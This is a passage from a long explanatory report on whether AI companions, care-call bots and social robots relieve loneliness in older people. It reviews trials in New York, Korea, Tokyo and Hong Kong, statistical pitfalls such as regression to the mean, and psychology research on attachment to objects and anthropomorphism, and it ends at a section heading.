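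Allison Marziliano, who studies loneliness at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, questioned how the state chooses users. Very lonely people are often less inclined to talk to others, she told WAMC, so an artificial companion could make their social lives worse. But Broadbent and colleagues report that ElliQ best suits older people who live alone and don't consider themselves socially active. So the people most likely to enjoy the robot may be the ones Marziliano worries about. A trial would need to report results for the loneliest users separately, because harm to them might not show up in an average across all users.

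Users also have more ordinary complaints about ElliQ. Rosemary Uzzo, who has an active social life in Westchester, liked having it read poetry to her but wanted it to offer more facts and history. Some users found its unprompted remarks annoying, and Niemiec sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone for a while. When Elicati says "ElliQ" to a visitor, the robot can interrupt their conversation. She also doesn't discuss personal matters with it because she doesn't quite trust a listening device.

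### Robots and care workers

Olsen told Fry that the robots are meant to "enhance—and not replace" people, and that he can't instantly send someone to an old woman's house. Care workers are scarce. Fry gives their median wage as $15.43 an hour, so the $780 that New York spends on each robot every year would pay for about 50 hours of a care worker's time, or roughly one hour a week, before overheads. Some people would probably prefer that hour to a robot, if the state could find workers to provide it.

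New York does not appear to have cut human services to pay for ElliQ. The 2026–27 budget keeps $68 million for older people waiting for services because of shortages of money or staff, according to the agency's summary in The Buffalo Criterion's *NYSOFA*. The robots cost about 1% of that. But when services have a waiting list, an agency can easily leave someone with a robot for longer than it intended.

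The financial incentive is plainer in Washington, where Medicaid now offers ElliQ as part of care at home. Skuler told Fierce Healthcare that the company had to change its pitch from how the robot helps older people to how it benefits a health plan or other payer. Keeping someone out of a nursing home for another year could save the state money and could also be what that person wants, but replacing a care worker's visit with a robot would save money too. Medicaid pays for both the robots and the care workers in Washington, so its billing records could show whether people receive fewer hours of human care after an ElliQ arrives.

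## Controlled trials with older people who live alone

ElliQ's published figures cover only people who had the robot, so they can't show how lonely those people would have been without it. South Korea has a simpler, much larger service that uses software to telephone old people and ask how they are. Researchers in Seoul have tested one version in a randomised trial but have not yet published the results. For now, the best evidence comes from smaller trials of robots and voice assistants, and from a large trial in Hong Kong in which the callers were human.

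### A call from Talking Buddy

The Korean company Naver Cloud runs a system called Talking Buddy, which phones tens of thousands of older people a day, according to ICT Health's *When no one calls, AI does* (2026). A call lasts a few minutes. The software asks how the person feels and how they slept, whether they have taken their medicines and been active, and whether anything is wrong. If it detects something unusual in the answers, it alerts a social worker, who decides what to do next.

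In 2024, Chung Yun-hee, 77, was vomiting and had severe abdominal pain when a bot called her. She managed a few words and hung up. The system flagged the conversation, a social worker arranged help, and surgeons operated on her for an acute hernia. Chung also liked the calls because she rarely had a chance to talk to her family. Other people know they are talking to a bot but still play the piano for it or invite it to lunch.

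One rescue doesn't show how often the system misses an emergency or sends a social worker out unnecessarily. The software can also misunderstand people, interrupt them and make promises it can't keep. But the alert is useful to someone who lives alone because it brings a person to their door. A similar pilot in Madrid phoned people over 75 and completed more than 2,000 conversations, and 646 people asked the city's services to follow up.

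### People who never pick up

In *Who is left behind?*, Choi, Khor and colleagues studied 2,990 people in Jeongeup, a rural area of South Korea, who had agreed to receive calls from Naver's CareCall service. Their average age was 78, and 36% lived alone. The service called each person 12 or 13 times over three months, but 11.2% (about 335 people) never answered.

People with lower incomes, people who had more difficulty with everyday tasks, and people who lived with someone else were more likely to never answer the calls. Those who lived with someone else may not have needed the service. The other two groups are more worrying, because someone who can't easily get to the phone might also lie on the floor for a day after a fall. An agency could treat every missed call as a possible emergency, but not if hundreds of people never answer.

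Among those who answered, people who lived alone, were older or had more symptoms of depression took more of their calls, which is encouraging for a service meant for isolated people. People with smartphones took fewer. There was no detectable relationship between how often people answered and how often they saw or spoke to family and friends. So these users don't seem to have been mainly people with nobody else to talk to, though a single survey can't show whether the calls later changed how often they saw others.

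### The Seoul trial

The trial that should show whether AI care calls relieve loneliness began enrolling people in April 2025. Its entry in the public ISRCTN trial registry, *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence care call service for older adults* (2025), describes the design. Researchers at Seoul National University recruited people aged 65 or over through four welfare centres. All were already receiving a government care service that included home visits, check-up calls from staff and health education. A computer assigned each person either to continue with that service alone or to receive AI calls as well.

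A large language model conducts the calls twice a week for 12 weeks. Each call includes one to three questions chosen at random from eight topics, such as meals, sleep, mood and social life. The person can talk about something else, but the software steers the conversation back towards health and well-being. If nobody answers, it calls up to three more times.

The researchers planned for 294 participants and enrolled 400, a total that may include some care workers. The main outcome is the change in loneliness, measured on a short form of the UCLA scale. The registry lists the trial as "double-blind", which can't be quite accurate because participants will know whether software has been phoning them. Even so, a trial of this size could detect a modest effect that the pilots would miss.

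As of December 2026, the results do not appear to be out. The trial was due to finish in March 2026, and the researchers intend to publish by the end of March 2027.

Both groups keep their human care, so the trial tests whether AI calls help when an agency adds them to visits. A good result would not show that the agency could cut the visits. The registered outcomes include the care workers' workload, job satisfaction and burnout, which could show whether the calls save staff time. The trial may not show whether participants saw fewer people, because the outcomes don't include a count of their contacts with others.

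Families might also respond to the calls by doing less. *Voice-Based Remote Care Program for Vulnerable Older Adults in a Rural Community*, a Korean pilot with no comparison group, tested a smart speaker combined with automated check-in calls. Participants answered nearly all the calls, and their depression and anxiety improved. Their caregivers' overall burden hardly changed (17.1 to 16.2 on a standard questionnaire, p = 0.12). On one item, though, caregivers felt less strongly that the older person had only them to depend on. This could be a healthy relief for caregivers, or the first step towards visiting less often.

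### Two reviews with different answers

Two reviews published in 2026 pooled the existing studies, and their results seem to conflict. Satake and colleagues found that older people were less lonely after using a conversational agent. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues) found no statistically significant effect on loneliness. The first review pooled changes in the same people over time, while the second compared people who had a device with people who didn't.

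| | Satake and colleagues | Gou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Studies pooled for loneliness | 10 | 3 randomised trials, 190 people |
| Comparison | The same people before and after | People with and without the device |
| Devices | Robots in four studies, voice assistants and other software in six | A voice assistant, a robot seal, a talking robot |
| Reduction in loneliness, in standard deviations | 0.35 | 0.67 |
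| 95% interval | 0.18 to 0.52 | −1.23 to 2.57 |

In both columns of the table, a positive number means loneliness fell. Gou and colleagues report the same result with the signs reversed, as −0.67 with an interval from −2.57 to 1.23.

The review that found no significant effect has the larger estimate, but its confidence interval is so wide that we can learn almost nothing from the estimate. On the 80-point UCLA scale, where scores typically have a standard deviation of about 10, the interval runs from roughly 12 points lonelier to 26 points less lonely. It is this wide partly because the three trials had sharply different results, and partly because the reviewers used a cautious method that, with only three trials, extends the interval 4.3 standard errors each way instead of the usual two. The trials are too inconclusive to show whether assistants work, so it would be wrong to cite the review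 as proof that they don't.

The three trials also differ widely. One tested voice assistant routines among 50 Americans over 12 weeks. Another tested weekly group sessions with Paro, a furry robot seal that doesn't talk, among 118 people with mild dementia in Taiwan. The third tested a talking robot among 33 people in British care homes over two weeks. In each trial, only some of the participants got the device. Of the three devices, only the voice assistant is much like something an older person might have at home.

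Satake and colleagues' estimate is more precise but less useful, because it lacks comparison groups. The studies were typically small, with a median of 18 people using the device, and in all 17 the people assessing the outcomes knew who had used it. Robots appeared to help more (0.48) than other devices (0.27), but the interval for robots ran from 0.02 to 0.94, so they may have been no better than the other devices.

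Satake and colleagues reviewed 17 studies published up to November 2024, none of which used a validated measure of social isolation. The only study with a large language model did not report the averages needed for pooling, so the pooled result includes no language models. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (Zhang and Qin, 2026) covered more recent work and still found that the better evidence concerned older conversational agents, voice systems and robots.

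### Regression to the mean

Loneliness scores can fall through regression to the mean even if a device does nothing. Someone's score depends partly on how lonely they usually are and partly on how things are going that week. A researcher who recruits people with high scores will get many who are usually lonely, but also some who filled in the form during a bad week. For most of that second group, the bad week has passed by the next measurement, so the average score of everyone recruited falls.

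Suppose the average score among older people in a town is 40, and a charity recruits a group who average 55. Suppose also that scores taken a few months apart have a correlation of 0.7, close to the figure of 0.73 that Russell reported for a year. Without any treatment, the group's expected average at the second measurement is

40 + 0.7 × (55 − 40) = 50.5.

The group's score has improved by 4.5 points without any intervention. If the charity had given them a talking robot in the meantime, it would probably have attributed the change to the robot.

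A fall of this size could account for the entire effect of 0.35 that Satake and colleagues found in their review. They calculated the effect by dividing the average change in scores by the standard deviation of the changes. The studies didn't report the correlation between people's two scores, so the reviewers assumed it was 0.5. Under that assumption, if scores have a standard deviation of 10 both times, the changes do too, and the charity's 4.5-point fall would count as an effect of 0.45. A group that started at about 52 would produce the whole 0.35 by itself.

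Regression to the mean may not have produced this result. Ten of the 17 studies recruited people because they lived alone, whether or not they were having a bad week, and a group with average scores would not be expected to drift. Satake and colleagues list regression to the mean among the limitations of their estimate and caution that the few controlled trials found only small differences between groups.

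Regression to the mean can also make a device seem to work best for the people who respond to it most warmly. Satake and colleagues describe a study in which lonelier people were more likely to greet a voice assistant as they would a person, and those who did later became less lonely. Treating the device as company may have helped. But because these people were lonelier at the start, their loneliness was also likely to fall more, however they greeted the device.

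In a randomised trial, both groups drift back by about the same amount, so regression to the mean largely cancels out.

### A robot in Tokyo with people behind it

Murayama and Takase ran a controlled trial in and around Tokyo, reported in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*. They recruited 73 people who lived alone and scored as lonely on a three-question test, and randomly gave half of them a small robot called BOCCO emo for four weeks. The other half got nothing until the study was over. The 68 people who finished had an average age of 82, and 64 of them were women.

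Loneliness fell from 41.2 to 37.4 in the group with the robot and from 39.3 to 38.9 in the group without it. The difference between the two changes was 3.1 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 5.9. Well-being improved too, by 1.9 points on a 25-point scale, but there was no clear effect on depression.

The comparison group's scores fell by only 0.6 points, so regression to the mean was small here. That may be because the researchers selected people with one questionnaire and measured the change with another, so some of the regression would have happened before the baseline measurement.

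The main problem with using this trial as evidence for AI is that trained operators, working in shifts around the clock, wrote BOCCO emo's replies. When a woman told the robot about her day, it sent her message to an operator and read the operator's reply aloud. The robot delivered greetings, quizzes and reminders automatically, and relatives could send messages through it. Participants exchanged messages with it an average of 5.5 times a day.

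The participants were getting attention from people through a machine. Murayama and Takase think the result probably extends to automated robots, because their users describe similar experiences. But they also report that participants found the conversations more authentic because humans wrote them. A language model might now write replies that are just as kind, but this trial can't show whether they would help as much when the user knows that nobody wrote them.

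There are other reasons to be careful. Participants knew which group they were in, and SECOM, a company that provided the service, paid for the study and helped collect the data. The researchers had planned the trial on the assumption that a seven-point difference would be meaningful, but they found less than half of that. Three points is still a difference, but for an average person it would mean moving one step on three of the 20 questions.

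Unlike the studies that Satake and colleagues reviewed, the trial also measured contact with other people, by asking participants how often they met or phoned friends, neighbours and relatives. Contacts stayed at about 37 a month in both groups. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether users who are old and live alone replace human contact with conversational AI, and it's mildly reassuring. But the interval includes a loss of up to 7.6 contacts a month, about a fifth of the total, and four weeks is a short time for people to lose touch with friends.

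### A doll and a familiar voice

Korean researchers have studied more people for longer, though without a comparison group. Hyodol is a talking doll that looks and behaves like a small grandchild. It asks about meals, pain, sleep and medicines, offers songs and quizzes, and shares what it records with relatives and welfare centres. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, followed 278 users in areas with few medical services. Their average age was 81, and 93% lived alone.

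After about six months, the average loneliness score had fallen from 44.0 to 41.3. The number of people at high risk of depression fell from 92 to 51, a 45% decrease.

It's hard to know how much of this was due to the doll. The participants began receiving home care at about the same time and also had video interviews about their mood with psychological researchers, some of them followed by a psychiatrist. People tend to start care when they are doing badly, so regression to the mean may have contributed. The surveys also took place in different seasons, the first from December to March and the second from July to November, and an 81-year-old in the countryside can get out more in September than in January.

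People who started more conversations with the doll had larger improvements in depression. The 21 people who started the most improved by 4.7 points on a 15-point scale, compared with 1.0 for the 22 who started the fewest. Talking to the doll may have helped, or those who talked to it more may have been more depressed to begin with, like the people in Jeongeup who took more of their calls, and so had more room to improve. The 14 participants whom clinicians had diagnosed with significant depressive symptoms did not improve significantly, though an improvement could easily go undetected in a group that small.

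Bang Chun-ja, a 78-year-old who lives alone, says she prefers her childlike AI doll to people (Geo News, *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly*, 2026). Jung and colleagues did not count visits or calls, so their study could not show whether users like her saw fewer people.

In *Wellness Calls for Older Adults Using Cloned Familiar Voices*, Noufi and Ravi (2026) tried to make automated calls more personal by copying the voice of a relative or friend. Their pilot offered 36 people aged 65 or over one call a week for eight weeks. All of them stayed to the end, and they completed 284 of the 288 calls. That is a far better record than CareCall's in Jeongeup, but the participants were volunteers in a paid study. Eight of them phoned the service again after the study ended, making ten calls in all.

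Participants' loneliness did not change significantly, and the pilot had no comparison group. People seemed to respond best to the voices of siblings and adult children, but only four participants had a sibling's voice, so the evidence for this is very weak. Participants complained mostly about whose voice it was, and the team struggled to recruit people willing to have their voices copied.

An assistant that uses a relative's cloned voice could displace that relative more easily than other assistants could. A son who knows that an assistant with a good copy of his voice phones his mother every Wednesday may feel that his own Sunday call matters less, and she may feel the same. A larger trial should record how often the relatives themselves call.

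### Lonely volunteers in Hong Kong

An agency considering an AI caller should compare it with a human caller as well as with no calls. The best evidence on human callers comes from *Layperson-Delivered Telephone-Based Behavioral Activation Among Low-Income Older Adults* (Kwok, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which reports a trial run in Hong Kong during the COVID-19 pandemic. The trial enrolled 1,151 people aged 65 or over who were lonely, poor, living alone and without internet at home. Their average score on the UCLA Loneliness Scale was about 51.

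Each participant was due to get eight half-hour calls over four weeks from a volunteer with 12 hours of training. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three kinds of call. In the behavioural activation calls, the volunteer helped the person choose activities that mattered to them, such as seeing more people, and plan around possible obstacles. In the mindfulness calls, the volunteer taught exercises in attention and acceptance. In the befriending calls, the two chatted about the weather, television or the news.

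The befriending calls are the closest to what a companion chatbot usually offers, and they reduced loneliness least on the UCLA scale. That group's average score fell by about 0.9 points during the month of calls, but two months later it was no longer significantly below its starting level. By then, the behavioural activation group had improved by 1.96 points more than the befriending group, and the mindfulness group by 1.49 points more.

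These advantages are small. On a second loneliness questionnaire, behavioural activation did no better than befriending, and mindfulness did slightly worse. About half of the participants had dropped out by the three-month survey.

*Behavioral Activation and Mindfulness Interventions in Reducing Loneliness and Improving Well-Being* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that after a year the structured calls still had an advantage over befriending, but it had shrunk to about 0.7 points on the UCLA scale, well below the 2.86 points that the researchers considered meaningful for an individual. By then 61% of participants had dropped out. When the researchers looked only at people who had completed most of their calls, the advantage was no longer statistically significant.

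The 0.7 points here and the 3.1 points in Tokyo don't show that a robot works better than a volunteer, because the comparison group in Tokyo got nothing, while everyone in Hong Kong got calls from a person. Without a group that got no calls, the Hong Kong trial can show that one kind of call was slightly better than another, but not how much any of them helped. Average loneliness fell in all three groups over the year, which could be due to the calls, regression to the mean or the end of the pandemic restrictions.

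Unlike most of the device studies, the trial included a standard measure of social isolation. Six months after the start, people who received structured calls had slightly larger social networks than those in the befriending group, by about one point on a 30-point scale. Tang and colleagues estimate that this difference in networks accounted for 13.5% of the effect of behavioural activation on loneliness and 18% of the effect of mindfulness. The estimates are shaky, but they suggest that a caller can help a little by getting someone to see other people.

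Devices may show a similar pattern for depression. Gou and colleagues found that programs built around mental exercises reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations, while those meant mainly as company had no clear effect (0.07, with an interval from −0.33 to 0.47). The intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. Still, the results give designers some reason to build an assistant that asks "Who could you have lunch with on Thursday?" and asks on Friday how it went. Software could follow a behavioural activation script quite easily, and it could continue past the four weeks each Hong Kong participant got.

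### Replacing the callers

None of these trials compared AI callers directly with human ones, so they can't show that software would work as well as the Hong Kong volunteers. An agency that replaced the volunteers with software now would be giving up a service with modest evidence for one with weaker evidence.

The usual argument for replacing human callers with AI is cost. ICT Health calculates that calling everyone over 65 in the Netherlands for five minutes a day would take about 114 million hours a year. That would require some 63,000 full-time workers, each spending five hours a day on the phone, which is more than any government will hire for this work.

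But the Hong Kong programme needed only a single course of calls, totalling four hours per person. Offering it to all 3.76 million older Dutch people would take about 15 million hours. Offering it only to the lonely, about 23% of older Europeans by an estimate that ICT Health cites, would take about 3.5 million. That no longer looks impossible, though it would still require many volunteers, and the figure excludes the time needed to train and supervise them.

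A four-week course of calls would not have caught Chung's hernia, though. A daily check needs a caller available every day for years, and software can do that at a scale people can't. It would be sensible for software to make the routine checks and for people to use the time saved for longer calls and visits. But an agency under pressure to save money could just as easily use the software to replace human contact, keeping the checks and dropping the longer calls and visits.

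Replacing the Hong Kong volunteers with a chatbot would also take away their chance to benefit from making the calls. The researchers had recruited 375 people aged 50 to 70 because they were lonely too. To test whether phoning others would also help the callers, they randomly assigned 185 of them to volunteer and the rest to classes and social gatherings.

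## Experiments on attachment to objects

Bang Chun-ja, the 78-year-old Korean who prefers her AI doll to people, seems attached to it. Trials that measure loneliness can't show why someone forms such a bond or whether it does harm. Psychologists have studied both questions with ordinary belongings, such as phones and headphones. They found that people rely more on objects when they doubt that other people will be there for them, and that this reliance isn't always associated with feeling worse.

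These findings need care, because the participants were mainly students and online volunteers, not isolated people, and most of the objects couldn't talk.

### Secure bases and security blankets

Object attachment is an emotional bond with a thing. People feel comfort when the thing is near and distress when someone takes it away. The idea extends attachment theory, which began with infants. John Bowlby proposed that children have an innate drive to stay close to their caregivers because infants who did so were more likely to survive. Adults direct the same drive toward partners and friends.

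Keefer (2014), in *The Use of Material Objects as a Secure Base*, describes two kinds of security that people get from attachment relationships. A safe haven is someone to turn to when something has gone wrong. A secure base is someone who would help if needed, and knowing this makes it easier to take risks. A toddler who falls over and runs to her father is using him as a safe haven. If she dares to cross the playground to look at a dog because she knows her father is on the bench, he is her secure base.

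People whose caregivers were unpredictable may develop attachment anxiety, a constant worry that others won't be there when needed. People whose caregivers rejected them may develop attachment avoidance, a reluctance to depend on anyone.

The psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott called a small child's blanket or teddy bear a "transitional object". The child can hold and fully control it, and it is available when a parent isn't. It helps the child learn to cope with being apart from the parent, and the child is then expected to outgrow it. *Attachment to Objects as a Compensatory Strategy* (Keefer, 2011) cites a study of Israeli adolescents in which those with more anxiety, hostility and depression were more likely to have a comfort object. The object needn't have caused these problems, since unhappy teenagers need more comfort.

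An AI assistant at a polar station could be a transitional object in Winnicott's sense if a cook relied on it in July and hardly used it after going home in November.

### When other people seem unreliable

*Attachment to objects as compensation for close others' perceived unreliability* (Keefer, Landau and colleagues, 2012) reports three experiments on why adults become attached to objects. Keefer's 2011 master's thesis appears to describe the first two in more detail.

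In the first experiment, 99 online volunteers wrote about times when either someone close to them or a stranger had let them down or helped them. They then rated statements such as "When I am anxious I desperately need to be close to my belongings." Attachment to belongings averaged 3.16 among those who wrote about someone close letting them down, 2.66 among those who wrote about a close person's help, 2.65 for helpful strangers and 2.41 for unhelpful ones. The difference between the two groups who wrote about close people was about half a standard deviation, but it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046).

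In the second experiment, 48 volunteers wrote about being let down either by people close to them or by themselves. Those who wrote about other people were again more attached to their belongings (3.17 against 2.51), and they also had higher attachment anxiety. Keefer and colleagues concluded that writing about being let down by others made people more anxious about their relationships, and that this anxiety made them more attached to their things. They found no such role for attachment avoidance.

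The evidence that anxiety in particular explains the effect is weak. The 95% interval for the part of the effect mediated by anxiety was 0.02 to 0.50, which barely excludes zero and is nearly the same as the interval for avoidance, −0.02 to 0.45. The experiment also randomised only the writing task, so anxiety and attachment to belongings could have risen together without one causing the other.

The third experiment tested whether people felt distress at separation, a standard sign of attachment. Scientific American's *Why We Become So Attached to Our Belongings* reports that undergraduates wrote about doubts in either their relationships or their abilities, then handed over their phones, to be returned once they finished another writing task. Students who had written about their relationships felt more anxious without their phones and finished the task faster. The result held after the researchers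 allowed for how useful each student considered the phone for keeping in touch, which makes it less likely that the students simply wanted to text a friend.

Small experiments like these often overestimate effects. The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies for *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* and found effects that were, on average, half as large as in the originals. If the true effect in Keefer's second experiment were also half the reported size, another study with 48 people would detect it about one time in four.

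### Readier to explore

In a 2014 dissertation, Keefer tested whether objects also benefit people. In the first of its five experiments, 103 students memorised sentences about either trusting relationships or uncertain ones, such as "Jean is worried her boyfriend will leave her." Each student then wrote their own initials, the name of someone close, or something they wished they owned on a piece of paper and put it in a picture frame on the desk. Finally, they rated their interest in new people, experiences and ideas from 1 to 7.

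| Written in the frame | Interest after sentences about trust | Interest after sentences about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Own initials | 5.50 | 4.89 |
| Someone close | 5.47 | 5.49 |
| A wanted object | 4.94 | 5.41 |

Reading about uncertain relationships made students less interested in exploring, unless they then thought of a close person or an object they wanted. But among students who had read about trust, thinking of an object lowered interest in exploring about as much as reading about uncertain relationships had.

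Two further experiments, with 79 and 104 students, made people doubt their relationships. Those with stronger doubts were more interested in exploring after thinking of an object than after thinking of someone close (5.61 versus 4.93 in the smaller study). In an online experiment with 208 adults, people high in attachment anxiety felt more secure after writing about a wanted object than about someone close, while people low in anxiety felt less secure.

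An assistant that tries to comfort an old woman by reminding her of her son might therefore make her feel worse if she fears that he is losing interest in her. It might do better to help her find out whether he is.

In the last experiment, 106 students tried on headphones after reading a fake review that described them as either dependable or impressive to other people. Students with high attachment anxiety were more willing to explore if they had read that the headphones were dependable, while those with low anxiety were more willing if they had read that the headphones were impressive. So the anxious students seem to have benefited from an object they could count on, rather than from any attractive object.

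In four of the five experiments, participants thought about an object they wanted, typically a better version of something they already had, such as a new car. Wanting an object is quite different from being attached to a cherished belonging. Keefer also measured the effects within minutes and did not establish whether they last. In the dissertation, Keefer warns that relying on objects could harm relationships, because partners would have fewer chances to support each other.

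### Comparing people and comparing days

Keefer and Rothschild (2021), in *Attachment Anxiety Mitigates the Well-Being Costs of Object Attachment*, studied how attachment to belongings relates to well-being, first in 394 people and then in a diary study of 413. People more attached to their belongings generally had worse well-being. But among people who felt insecure about their relationships, this link disappeared, and on some measures it reversed.

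A comforting object may matter more to someone who doubts that anyone will help. For a widow who has nobody she trusts, her late husband's coat may be one of the few things that calm her. A widow with dependable friends gains little from clinging to the coat, and doing so may be a sign that something else is wrong. These findings are correlational, so another difference between the two women could explain why one is doing better.

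The diary study's results also depended on the type of comparison. Keefer and Rothschild found the role of insecurity only in the between-person comparison, which tests whether people who are more attached to their belongings than others are also worse off. In the within-person comparison, which follows the same person over time, people had better well-being at times when they were more attached to objects than usual.

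The two results can both be true, as the invented scores below show. Each woman rates her well-being and her attachment to her belongings from 0 to 10 on three evenings.

| | Ruth: attachment | Ruth: well-being | Joan: attachment | Joan: well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Tuesday | 3 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Wednesday | 4 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Average | 3 | 8 | 7 | 4 |

Joan is more attached to her things than Ruth is to hers, and has much lower well-being. Yet both women feel better on evenings when they are more attached than usual. A one-time survey would show only the difference between them, and someone might wrongly conclude that Joan would feel better if her family cleared out her cupboards.

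The same mistake is easy to make with assistants. If people who talk to an assistant for two hours a day are lonelier than people who talk to it for ten minutes, this might be because lonely people talk to it more. Each of them might still feel better on the days they talk to it more. A care agency that only compared users with each other could withdraw an assistant that helps them.

If people feel better on days when they feel more attached to an object, that doesn't prove the attachment helps them either. Keefer and Rothschild's diary study can't show whether attachment improved people's mood or a good mood made them fonder of their things. Something can also bring relief each evening and do harm over a year. If Joan feels calmer whenever she stays in with her assistant, she may stop seeing her friends even though no evening feels worse than the last.

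Insecurity about relationships also differs from isolation. A cook wintering at Concordia may be sure of his sister's love but unable to see her until November. A prisoner in solitary confinement who doesn't know whether his family still wants to visit, or whether the prison would allow it, is closer to the insecure people in these studies.

### Loneliness and anthropomorphism

Anthropomorphism means attributing a mind, feelings or intentions to something that isn't human. Epley, Akalis and colleagues (2008) argued in *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* that lonely people do this to make up for missing human company. They reported that chronically lonely people saw gadgets as more humanlike, and that making people feel lonely had similar effects on how they thought about pets and supernatural beings.

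In *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism*, Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci (2016) replicated the link between loneliness and anthropomorphism in 178 people and tested whether they could weaken the tendency to anthropomorphize. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to “Reconnect” Through Anthropomorphism*, some participants imagined being with someone they loved and trusted, while others imagined being with an acquaintance. They then rated four gadgets, including an alarm clock that rolls off the nightstand when it rings. Those who had thought of a loved one saw the gadgets as less human. Attachment anxiety predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did.

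Larger replications have cast doubt on the link with loneliness. A reviewer noted in *Are loneliness and free will beliefs associated with anthropomorphism?* (Chambers, 2022) that the 2008 study of gadgets had only 20 participants. The Open Science Collaboration repeated one of the experiments with 78 people and found insufficient evidence that feeling disconnected strengthened belief in supernatural beings, according to a review published by Peer Community in Registered Reports.

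In the largest test, Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) surveyed 885 Americans about gadgets, pets and supernatural beings, and found little or no link between loneliness and anthropomorphism (*Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*). In Peer Community in Registered Reports' *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter reviews #750*, they acknowledged that many answers were at the bottom of the scale and that the different measures of anthropomorphism hardly agreed with each other. They had also kept the gadgets used in 2008, which may have seemed dated.

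Other research links anthropomorphism to both loneliness and social connection. In *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies*, a study that included 217 adults, lonelier people anthropomorphised more, but people with more social ties also reported having anthropomorphised more as children. PsyPost's *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots* describes research in which feeling connected to others made people see robots as more human.

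There isn't good evidence that loneliness by itself makes people mistake a machine for a friend. The studies also provide little evidence about how people see current chatbots. Hardly anyone, lonely or not, thinks a rolling alarm clock has feelings. But a chatbot can ask about a user's sister by name, so many people who aren't lonely may find it humanlike too.

Seeing an object as human may also be useful. In *Is There Anybody Out There?*, Keefer (2016) reported an experiment in which undergraduates who tended to anthropomorphise felt more secure after being reminded of a favourite belonging than of someone close. This security made them more motivated to grow as people. But Bartz and colleagues warned that relying on objects could let disconnected people put off the riskier step of making friends.

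### Hoarding

Attachment to objects clearly does harm in hoarding disorder, which affects about 4% to 5% of adults, according to Scientific American. People with the disorder keep acquiring possessions and can't part with them, even when the piles endanger their health or drive away their families. Some feel responsible for their possessions as if the objects were alive, and describe throwing one away as losing part of themselves.

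Attachment anxiety may make people more vulnerable to hoarding. Loneliness could also contribute, but hoarding can itself cause loneliness because it's hard to invite people into a cluttered home. Hoarding is also difficult to treat. A 2015 analysis cited by Scientific American found that cognitive behavioural therapy produced a clinically significant improvement in only about 35% of people.

A harmful bond with an assistant could be harder to notice than hoarding. A daughter visiting her mother will see hoarded newspapers in the hall, but she may not notice that her mother spends six hours a day talking to a tablet. The mother might also feel guilty about leaving the assistant alone, much as some hoarders feel obliged to care for their possessions. But hoarding isn't a direct model for heavy chatbot use, because much of the harm from hoarding comes from physical clutter.

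### When the object talks back

Winnicott thought that objects comfort people because they are passive and fully under the person's control. Keefer's experiments relied on this assumption but did not test it directly. In the 2014 dissertation, Keefer suggested that a talking assistant such as Siri might be less comforting because it is less predictable, or more comforting because it resembles a supportive person. If it resembles a person too closely, someone who distrusts people might start to distrust it too.

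Users have some control over an assistant, since it answers at any hour and they can end the conversation without hurting anyone. But they can't fully predict its replies, and its maker can change its personality overnight or withdraw it. A blanket may wear out, but its maker can't alter it or take it back. The headphone experiment suggests that dependability matters most to people who are unsure of others, so those who find an assistant most comforting may also be the most upset when it changes.

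An assistant's memory of past conversations is likely to strengthen a user's attachment to it. The philosopher Wonderly (2016) describes a kind of attachment in which someone needs a particular object and feels less well and less capable without it. This is different from caring about the object for its own sake. An assistant that has stored a winter of conversations about a crew member's quarrels is harder to replace than a pair of headphones. A user might therefore need a particular assistant even while knowing that it is software.

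Designers also influence how human a product seems. In *Technology as a Social Companion*, Christoforakos and Diefenbach (2022) report two smartphone experiments. In the second, with 236 people, those who wanted to socialise were more likely to see the phone as human. The link was strongest among those who tended to anthropomorphise, provided that the phone's appearance and behaviour encouraged it. A company could make an assistant less humanlike for users who seem to be growing too dependent, though it might lose business.

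Research suggests that the people who become attached to AI companions differ from those who become attached to belongings. *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness* (Ciriello, Gal and Turel, 2026) reports a survey of 277 active users of AI companions. Lonelier users felt less intimacy with their companion if they were secure in their relationships, but more if they were avoidant or ambivalent (alternating between wanting closeness and withdrawing from it). The results for anxious users were mixed.

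In Keefer's experiments, attachment anxiety seemed to matter more than avoidance, but the distinction was weak. Ciriello and colleagues suggest that avoidant people can accept closeness from an AI companion because they control it and it seems safe. Such a companion might appeal to a polar crew member who would never confide in a colleague, but it might also remove one of the few reasons that person had to try to confide in one.

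People answered the survey only once, so it can't show whether loneliness led to intimacy or the other way round. It also included only people who were already using a companion. Intimacy with software isn't a measure of harm, since a user could feel close to it and still phone a friend every evening.

Comparing chatbot users with non-users also can't show how any one user would fare without the chatbot. Ciriello and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Herbener and Damholdt in which adolescents who turned to chatbots were lonelier and felt less supported than those who didn't. Following the same users over time is more informative. Research described in PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* suggests that loneliness may both lead to chatbot use and increase after it.

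Older users in Ciriello and colleagues' survey reported more intimacy with their companions even when they weren't especially lonely. If the same is true of older people who can't leave home, an agency that checks only its loneliest clients for signs of dependence will miss some who have become attached.

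## Long studies of chatbot use and loneliness

The results of studies that measure chatbot users more than once depend on how long the studies last. People feel less lonely straight after talking to a chatbot. After a few weeks of daily use, researchers have found no clear change in loneliness. Over a year, people who turn to chatbots more for company report feeling more isolated.

The evidence gets weaker as the studies get longer. In the shortest studies, researchers randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot or not, but in the year-long study participants chose for themselves whether to use one. Nearly all participants across the studies also led ordinary lives and could go out and meet someone.

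### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

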